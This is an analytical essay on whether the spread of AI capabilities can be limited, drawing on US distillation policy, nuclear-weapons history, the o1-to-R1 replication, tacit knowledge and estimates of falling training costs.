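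American officials have mostly responded with warnings and proposals. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models, ASIS International reported. The administration promised to crack down on the companies involved.

The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a draft would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models. The government would then consider sanctions, including adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed organisations. Congress had evidently not passed the act by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case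 for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

A narrower bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October and went to a House committee. It would direct the standards agency NIST to work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Defining these attacks will be difficult, because a broad definition could also cover American developers who train on the outputs of closed models.

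In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three measures on China to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. All three concern chips or chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

Sanctions could deter a company that wants to buy American goods or sell to American customers, provided the government can show who was responsible. So far the accusers have made their case mainly in company posts, letters and government advisories, where nobody can cross-examine them. The House committee on China has recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, which would test the evidence more rigorously. But a US conviction would be hard to enforce against a company in China.

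Another approach is to reduce demand for distilled models. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They cited distillation as one of their concerns. Their investigation found that Airbnb was using Alibaba's models for customer support, and that Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's.

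## Is showing that something can be done an irreversible step?

A rival that has never sent a request to o1 or Claude still knows that those models exist and roughly what they can do. According to the existence-proof argument, this knowledge matters by itself, because demonstrating a capability permanently removes others' doubt that it is possible. They may then put more money and people into building their own version.

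The argument that a demonstration is irreversible combines two claims, that people will permanently believe the result is possible and that this belief makes replication faster or more likely. The first is hard to dispute if the demonstration was genuine. A developer can delete its model, but everyone who saw it work still knows that it worked, and only evidence of fraud or error would change their minds. Most disagreement is about how much the belief helps others replicate the result.

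### Four kinds of hazardous information

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Four of his categories describe what a developer might give away. The definitions below are his, but the AI examples are not.

| Category | What creates the risk | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | specific data, such as a blueprint | a file of weights, or the exact settings of a training run |
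| Idea hazard | a general idea, even without the details | rewarding a model only when a program finds its answer correct |
| Attention hazard | drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known | a famous product that uses a little-noticed published method |
| Template hazard | an example that others can imitate, such as a way of organising work | the way a leading company structures its research teams |

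In his discussion of idea hazards, Bostrom writes that merely showing something is possible can make it more likely that someone will replicate it, and gives the nuclear bomb as an example. The general idea may be enough for a "suitably prepared developer", who can work out the details.

A demonstration can also create an attention hazard. Someone looking for a powerful technology can't investigate every option, and a striking result shows which ones deserve a closer look. This can happen even if the method was published years earlier.

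Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often draw attention to it too, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. He names the hazards in his paper but does not try to measure how common or serious they are, so the evidence has to come from particular cases.

### The secret of 1945

The best-known version of the existence-proof argument came from scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. In autumn 1945, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago wrote in a statement, which Time quoted, that the greatest secret about the bomb had been "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully". They had needed three years to get from the laboratory to the battlefield, and they expected other countries to need two to five.

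Thorfin Hogness, a chemist who had directed part of the project, made the same argument in a late 1945 article that the University of Chicago Magazine has republished. He recalled that before Hiroshima, some of the project's scientists had wanted the government never to use the bomb, even in a test. Other countries might then have assumed that the project had failed and decided not to try. Critics replied that the secret would get out anyway and that the government would have to account for $2 billion in spending.

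Ten German scientists who had worked on nuclear research or related physics heard the news of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British were holding them and secretly recording their conversations. *Bomb Apologetics*, by Bernstein and Cassidy, includes excerpts from the transcripts. Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of the group, at first suggested that some amateur had fooled the Americans. Later that evening, he admitted to a colleague that he had never worked out how much material a bomb would need, because he had never believed anyone could produce the material.

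Eight days after Hiroshima, Heisenberg outlined a proper calculation of the bomb's critical mass to the other German scientists held at Farm Hall. Bernstein and Cassidy found no convincing evidence that he had done this calculation during the war. The newspapers he read at Farm Hall may have given him some details, but he had no laboratory and no new data of his own. The main change was that he now knew a bomb could be built.

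The Soviet government responded on a much larger scale. It had approved an atomic project in September 1942 but kept it small while fighting Germany, according to the historian Sergey Radchenko in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee to supervise all work on atomic energy. The Special Committee's chairman, the security chief Lavrentiy Beria, could draw on teams of scientists, hundreds of geological expeditions and thousands of prisoners. The Soviet Union had a bomb by August 1949, well within the range the Chicago scientists had predicted.

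The Soviet case can't show what the demonstration achieved on its own, because the United States published an official account of the project at almost the same time. General Leslie Groves had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it, and the government released the *Smyth Report* on 12 August 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. It described the work in general terms for scientists and engineers. The Chicago scientists thought it revealed the "most essential secret" by showing which approaches led to a bomb, and thought a trained staff could follow any of them step by step. But Frank von Hippel writes that other countries found it useful for teaching and had to fill in the details themselves.

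Soviet readers studied the report closely. The first edition mentioned an unexpected technical problem that had nearly stopped part of the project, and someone removed that sentence from the next American edition. The Russian translation generally followed the later edition but included the missing sentence word for word. Anyone who compared the two American editions could see which detail the Americans had wanted to take back.

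Soviet spies had also been collecting information about the bomb since 1941, and in January 1946 Stalin told the project's scientific head to work quickly and rely on that information. Soviet scientists therefore had proof that a bomb was possible, a published outline and stolen details within a short time of one another, and nobody can say how many months each saved.

The Chicago scientists and Hogness also had a reason to play down the value of the remaining secrets, because they feared that strict secrecy would damage research. Hogness was arguing against a bill that would have let a government commission control nuclear science. But he did not claim that proof a bomb could be built was enough to let other countries build one. He thought they lagged mainly in industry and know-how, and that giving them the basic science might not get them a bomb even a day sooner.

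### How proof changes a decision

A simple calculation shows how a demonstration could affect a company that learns nothing about the method. Suppose a project costs $50 million and brings in $200 million if it succeeds, but nothing if it fails. The company's average gain is then:

```
average gain = chance of success × 200 − 50

before the demonstration:  0.15 × 200 − 50 = −20
after the demonstration:   0.90 × 200 − 50 = 130
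```

At a 15% chance of success, the company would lose $20 million on average, so it should stay out. At 90%, it would gain $130 million on average. The cost and the prize are the same in both cases, and only the company's estimate of its chances has changed.

The project breaks even at a 25% chance of success. A company that had already put its chances at 40% would expect to gain $30 million and would have started without seeing anyone else succeed. The demonstration might still lead that company to spend more or hire faster.

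The jump to 90% also assumes that the company is good at this kind of work. Its chance of success is the chance that the thing is possible, multiplied by the chance that the company could do it if so. A strong company might see a one in six chance that the thing is possible and a 90% chance that it could do it if so, which gives 15%. A demonstration proves that the thing is possible, so the company's chance of success rises to 90%. A weak company, with only a 10% chance of doing it even if it is possible, goes from under 2% to 10% and would still lose $30 million on average.

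Coming second can also change how much success is worth. If the first company has already won most of the customers, success might bring in only $60 million, and the strong company's average gain would shrink to $4 million. In a military contest, success may instead be worth more, because a government has more reason to want a weapon once its rival has one.

A demonstration can also narrow the search for a method. Suppose exactly one of ten plausible methods works, and each costs $10 million to test. A company that tests them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, at a cost of $55 million. If details of the demonstration rule out seven of the methods that don't work, the average falls to two attempts and $20 million.

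Even if a demonstration doesn't rule out any methods, it gives a team a reason to continue after failures. A team that thinks there is a one-in-six chance that any of the ten methods works should lower that estimate to about 9% after five have failed, and may well give up. If the team knows that one of them works, the same five failures raise the chance that the next attempt will succeed from 10% to 20%.

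### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a more recent test, because the company showed what the model could do without publishing how it was made. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model on 12 September 2024, reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 American students on a qualifying contest for the country's mathematics olympiad. People could use an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT straight away, so competitors didn't have to rely on OpenAI's claims alone.

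In the announcement, OpenAI did hint at its method, saying it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think productively in its chain of thought. In an October talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI researchers El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024) added that this training had helped o1 break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors. A competitor could therefore rule out some explanations, such as a larger model trained in the usual way, but still had to guess how OpenAI set the rewards.

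Some of the first guesses were probably wrong. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes one research team's work between the announcement and 8 October, less than four weeks later. The team made four attempts to construct long chains of reasoning. The main attempt used a reward model that scored individual steps and a tree of possible solution paths, which the team then turned into one long chain.

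DeepSeek later reported that two closely related ideas had failed in its own work, and R1 succeeded with a much simpler reward. Because o1 existed, researchers knew that some method worked, and the hint pointed them towards reinforcement learning, but they still pursued approaches that failed.

By November, the same project had found a shortcut in distillation. The title of *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) claims that it surpassed o1-preview "through Simple Distillation" and asks whether this was "Big Progress or Bitter Lesson". Distillation can produce a good score without revealing how OpenAI trained o1. The paper also proposes a 100-point scale that rates attempts to replicate o1 only on transparency. One of its yes-or-no questions is whether a team has documented its data well enough for others to replicate the work.

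DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, and Moonshot AI released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same month. Once DeepSeek knew what to run and had a strong pretrained model, its final reinforcement-learning runs took less than 12 days in total.

o1 may have helped most by giving teams a reason to persist. DeepSeek's trials with smaller models made no meaningful progress on contest maths. A team that had never heard of o1 could reasonably have decided that the method did not work, while one that knew about it had good reason to try again with a larger model. Whether DeepSeek reasoned this way is a guess, but it is what the calculation with ten methods would predict.

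### Publicity about GPT-3

In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier tried to estimate the effect of a demonstration. He looked for factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models without being strictly necessary. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, sponsored computing power second, and free software for training large models third.

The GPT-3 paper drew less attention than the results that users of OpenAI's API later posted on Twitter. Interest rose sharply only after those posts began. The posts were closer to an attention hazard than an idea hazard, because the paper had already explained the idea.

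Cottier also asked what would have happened if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or its earlier work on scaling laws, which predict how a language model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. He estimated that another developer would have taken about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months, to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it.

These estimates are rough. Cottier warned that many of his conclusions rested on logical arguments and intuition, and that he was generalising from a few similar cases. He was also very uncertain whether the publicity had changed the decisions of particular leading companies. The developers of all nine models he studied published details of their training, so his ranking can't separate the effect of knowing that GPT-3 worked from the effect of knowing how OpenAI built it.

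### Would others have done it anyway?

One objection is that similar work is usually under way already, so a demonstration only changes when others succeed. There is good evidence for this. DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm it later used to train R1, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that his colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, although GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The Soviet atomic project was almost three years old when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

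However, counting the projects already under way misses changes in their scale. The Soviet government turned a limited effort into its top priority within two weeks of Hiroshima, and Hogness thought German leaders might have spent a hundred times as much if they had feared an American bomb.

The objection is probably right that most major demonstrations affect when others succeed rather than whether they do. But nobody can reverse that change in timing. Six months is longer than the four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026, and defenders could have used that time to prepare.

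Bostrom adds that a leader can lose by advancing too fast. If a country can keep its weapons secret only until it is about one generation ahead of its enemies, developing new generations faster may just bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner, without increasing its lead. He suggests that a country with overwhelming conventional superiority might be unwise to rush to a fission bomb long before its enemies could build one.

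### Did o1's answers help?

Another objection is that o1 was more than a demonstration, because people could collect its answers. This is clearly correct for some of the replications. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* relied on distillation, so its results can't show what its team would have achieved from knowing only that o1 existed.

The objection is weaker for R1, because DeepSeek tested its method on a Qwen model older than o1 and showed that it works without o1's answers. DeepSeek may still have used some of those answers while developing R1, as American officials allege.

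We therefore can't use the four months between o1 and R1 to measure the effect of an announcement alone. Competitors had a working product, a hint about its method and a supply of its answers, all of which could have shortened that time. A company that announced a result but let nobody use the model would reveal less, and some people might not believe it, just as Heisenberg at first didn't believe the news about Hiroshima.

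### Belief without means

Knowing that something is possible does little for someone who can't build it. The German scientists at Farm Hall recognised this on the first evening, when Paul Harteck said that Germany could never have employed 56,000 workers on a bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the Germans had given up on a wartime bomb partly because they overestimated some of the technical difficulties, but also for sound economic reasons. A demonstration could have corrected the overestimates, but it would not have removed the economic obstacles.

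EleutherAI had the same problem with GPT-3. It knew what the model could do and copied settings from OpenAI's paper, which Cottier estimated saved it about a month. It also received free computing power from a cloud company. Its model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

This is the most serious limit on the existence-proof argument, but proof that something can be done can also help people get the means to do it. Heisenberg said that in 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask their government for 120,000 workers. A working bomb elsewhere would have made the request much easier to justify. Similarly, an engineer asking for a larger computing budget can point to a competitor's model. The effect should be strongest at organisations that already have the means and only need a reason to use them, such as DeepMind before GPT-3.

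## Can technical knowledge be lost again?

People rarely forget that something is possible, but they can lose the skill to do it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, because designing them depends partly on tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost when they died.

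In *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article, MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride could not explain how, and they teach children by letting them practise. Explicit knowledge, such as a diagram or an equation, can survive in a library as long as someone keeps the copies. MacKenzie accepts that much of the explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons is permanently public. But after a break of perhaps two generations, even a country that had kept every drawing would have to work out much of the craft again.

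### Evidence from the spread of the bomb

The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, its technical staff was about 3,000. Many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

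If written knowledge were enough, later countries should have needed much less time. MacKenzie's chronology shows the opposite:

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | a stolen description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
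| France | 1955 | 1960 | no known design help |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with the design |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb and had a detailed description of it from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number. He later said his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Britain had a further advantage, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could write a manual from memory. The British team still ran into so many practical problems that its finished bomb differed from the one it had meant to copy.

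These dates don't show how long the design work alone took, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and some had less money or less urgency than the wartime United States. The first Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian tests also all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if nobody can learn the craft without a teacher.

Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's records, but its first two bombs failed. One was so weak that it left its test tower standing. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes the failures partly to inexperience, but also notes that Livermore had deliberately tried new materials and techniques. A team that copied an older design might have succeeded.

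Some tacit knowledge is very simple and is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iran lost many of its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. Iran's engineers took some time to find the cause, but anyone can now learn from the article that the solution is to wear fabric gloves.

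### What designers say they know

Experienced judgement is harder to write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, designers used simulation programs with up to a million lines of code, but they said that the programs left out important physics and that knowing when to trust them took experience. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive energy.

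Interviewees estimated that a new weapons designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. They estimated that the United States had between fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s. One interviewee had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

The designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that computers could not replace testing. However, neither the minority who supported a ban nor the computer specialists denied that judgement mattered. A more serious limitation is that most interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, while a larger, cruder bomb leaves more.

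MacKenzie names two other limits on uninvention. People would still know that nuclear weapons had worked, and a country could find some of the necessary skills in its nuclear power industry or in other military work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted, in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

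### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists with no weapons experience, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily another country could design a bomb.

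The National Security Archive (2025), which has published records of the experiment, says the physicists could ask for computing and other unclassified help. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that it would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

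If he was right, three people recovered much of the design knowledge from libraries without training under a weapons designer. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of research that was unavailable to the Los Alamos scientists.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design was a success. Livermore's official critique reported that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers, and concluded that confidence in the expected explosive energy was "unwarranted". Wellerstein found nothing in the 1967 summary report to suggest that anyone except the physicists thought the design would work as expected.

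The records published in 2025 contain more favourable judgements. Livermore's James Frank, who edited the summary report, told officials at later briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". But government censors have removed the technical details behind these judgements, so outsiders still can't check them.

Even a sound design would not settle the argument about tacit knowledge, because nobody built the bomb. The physicists did not have to cast explosives or machine plutonium, the kind of practical work that had delayed the Soviet and British teams. The summary report assumed that a country would have explosives plants and workshops, and estimated that producing the plutonium would take a $60 million facility and several hundred employees.

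The physicists also got help that a real newcomer would lack. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could describe a test in writing, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back. Frank also placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

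Nautilus concludes that the shortage of uranium and plutonium, rather than a lack of scientific know-how, limits the spread of the bomb. The experiment supports this only for the know-how needed to produce a design. It did not test manufacturing skill, which is central to MacKenzie and Spinardi's case. Dennis concludes more cautiously that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it.

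### How far does the argument apply to machine learning?

Large training runs also depend on unwritten skill. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, the team kept a logbook and later published it. The run used 992 chips, and over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. At times the model's errors suddenly increased, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved version, reduce the size of the weight adjustments and try again. They could not have learned from a list of settings when to step in or how far back to go.

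Engineers take that judgement with them when they change jobs, and nuclear know-how has spread in a similar way. Carrigan found that countries with successful nuclear programmes rarely recruited foreign experts, but often sent their own scientists to work in foreign laboratories and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

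Meta made some of its know-how explicit by publishing the logbook. Engineers can also build know-how into tools. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine. Shared training libraries build in know-how about reinforcement learning in much the same way, although their users can inherit mistakes such as the length bias in GRPO.

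The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for finished models. A computer can copy a weight file exactly and verify the copy in moments, whereas bombs built from the same drawings can differ in small ways, and it takes an experienced designer to decide whether the differences matter. People can also run the model without help from those who made it. Someone may eventually have to adapt old software to new hardware, but that is much easier than training the model again.

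Code is also an exact record, but it leaves out the reasons for many of its settings. If every current AI engineer retired without a successor, newcomers could still run today's models and repeat many small experiments. They would have more trouble with a new training run on thousands of chips, where failures are expensive and few people have seen them.

Knowledge of how to train AI models is not being lost now, because companies are still training them and hiring people to do it. Beginners can also practise cheaply on small experiments like TinyZero. Fewer people know how to manage the largest training runs, and that skill would probably fade first if training at that scale stopped.

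Even then, the loss might be easy to reverse for some time. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) distinguishes between "weak" and "strong" decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but the equipment, skills and organisations remain. In strong decline, these have broken up so badly that they are very difficult to rebuild. The American nuclear weapons complex began to decline in the 1990s, and the government acted before the decline became strong. A halt to large AI training runs would at first produce only weak decline, because the code, chips and experienced staff would still be there.

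### Can AI agents take over the unwritten part?

MacKenzie described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. Researchers can now test this claim with AI agents, models that can use tools and work through a task over many steps. An agent that can rebuild a piece of research from its published paper has to supply whatever the paper leaves out.

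OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) gave agents 20 recent machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce the main results by writing their own code, without using the original. The papers' authors helped break the work down into 8,316 smaller requirements, and an AI judge decided which ones each agent had met. The best agent in the main comparison, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

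On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead in the early hours but then made little progress. It had trouble working out why an experiment failed and deciding what to try next, which is the part of the job that depends most on experience.

These scores are from April 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so they are only a starting point for judging what agents can do now. They also understate how hard it would be to replace an experienced engineer, because an agent could attempt the papers' experiments on a single graphics chip, and none required it to keep a thousand chips running for two months.

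A high score could also mean either that an agent has absorbed the field's unwritten habits from the many papers, programs and discussions in its training data, or that it lacks experienced judgement and makes up for it by trying many more variations than a person would. Trying many variations works when experiments are cheap but would be prohibitively expensive for the largest training runs.

If agents acquire this judgement, they will not necessarily make it explicit. A model could restart failing runs at the right time and still explain its decisions no better than the designer who gave up on his textbook. But its skill would be in its weights, which people can copy without understanding them. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on tacit knowledge passing only from person to person, so that it disappears when the last person who has it dies. This would no longer be true if an open-weight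 model had the same skill, because anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it could use that skill.

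## Does scarce computing power keep public algorithms out of reach?

Chips can't be copied as files, unlike weights, recipes and perhaps some skills. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. So of the many people who can read a recipe like DeepSeek's, only those with enough chips can use it. On this view, computing power is the last barrier to the spread of AI.

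Leading AI developers use huge and growing amounts of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ operations. That is a thousand times the minimum Cottier set for a GPT-3-like model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

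There is also good evidence that computing power determines who leads. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effect of computing power from those of release date, developer and individual model. Computing power explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing power than its rivals.

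But a barrier that keeps others from catching up with the leading developers doesn't necessarily keep them from reaching lower levels of capability. In the same data, the computing power that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score on the test fell by a factor of 50.

### How the cost of a fixed ability falls

An existing AI ability becomes cheaper to reproduce as better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations training takes, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years (a factor of about 1.4 a year). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar factor of 1.5 a year over six decades.

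The two gains multiply:

```
cost after t years = C / (a · h)^t

years until the cost falls from C to c = ln(C / c) / ln(a · h)
```

Here `C` is the cost today, `a` is the yearly gain from algorithms and data, and `h` is the yearly gain from hardware. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, with `a` at 3 and `h` at 1.4. The cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, to about $24 million after one year and $5.7 million after two, and reaches $1 million after about 3.2 years. If `a` is 6, the cost reaches $1 million after about 2.2 years. With hardware gains alone, that would take almost 14 years, so the time depends mainly on how fast algorithms and data improve.

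Costs have fallen at about this rate before. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify photos in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop by a factor of 200 in four years, or about 3.8 a year. The cost of training GPT-3 fell more slowly, perhaps because Meta deliberately kept the old design when it made its copy. The final training run for that copy cost about a seventh as much as the original had two years earlier.

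### How fast do algorithms improve?

The usual estimate of 3x a year comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computing power needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a reduction of about 2.7x a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrived at 6x by a different method. It combined many benchmarks into one capability score *C* and assumed that the score depends on the number of training operations *F*:

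```
C = k · ln(F) + b
```

*k* measures how much a model improves when its developer uses more computing power and changes nothing else, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta trained several sizes of each Llama generation in the same way, which makes it possible to estimate *k*. The average across three generations was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But *k* varied so much between the three generations that the plausible range for this yearly factor is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

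*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest estimates. For each of a series of scores, it measured how quickly the least computing power used to reach that score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

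| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Time for $100 million to fall to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 3.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | combined score on many benchmarks | about 6x | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, median | least computing used to reach a score, 2023–2025 | 16x | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | the same | about 60x | 1.0 year |

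The last column assumes that hardware improves 1.4 times a year.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured how fast followers catch up, and followers can train on the outputs of better models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a student model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities but took only 3% of the computing to train. This saving counts as progress only if one ignores the computing used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, so they missed gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models.

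The data are also limited. Companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, rates for single scores range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year, and some rest on only two record-setting models. One commenter argued that this makes the method unreliable, and that later models also look better because their developers tune them to popular benchmarks. MIRI's overall guess is 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

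Epoch AI's article gives a guess that the cost of a given run falls 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Even at 2x a year, a $100 million run would cost $1 million after a little over six and a half years. At 50x, it would take just over one year.

Someone with only public methods can probably expect one of the slower rates. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the field reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3x a year. Much of the remaining progress came from techniques particular to individual developers. By their estimate, Microsoft used computing about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect its small Phi models, which were trained on synthetic data aimed at particular skills, so a high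 score on one test is weaker evidence of how useful they are.

### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone can train a better model for the same money. The performance effect also helps those with the most money, so they can keep reaching new abilities first.

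For example, suppose three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, and training costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year. If an ability costs $1 billion today, the first developer can afford it now, the second in 3.2 years and the third in 6.4 years. But by the time the second developer can afford it, the first can spend its $1 billion on a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. In practice, the richest companies also increase their budgets every year, which widens their lead.

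Scarce computing power therefore keeps the newest abilities out of reach, but it delays access to any particular ability by only a few years. A company that sells AI models may care most about its lead. For someone worried about misuse, access to a particular ability often matters more than who is ahead, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a better one comes out.

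Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could still use their better models for defence, by finding software flaws before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

The leaders' advantage can also shrink where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much by spending more on them. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) goes further, arguing that the returns to computing diminish so quickly that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. The follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), acknowledges that this could take much longer if leading companies keep their improvements secret.

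Mertens and colleagues' results fit poorly with early convergence, because computing power explained even more of the best models' performance at the end of the period they studied than at the start. But their data cover less than three years, and the claim is about the long run.

### Do the best algorithms work only at large scale?

The calculation so far assumes that a better algorithm saves everyone the same share of their computing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the most important improvements save a much larger share in large training runs than in small ones.

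They started with small models and removed one modern improvement at a time, measuring how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, all the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient. These changes included a switch from the older LSTM network design to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested changes brought the total gain to about 76x. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

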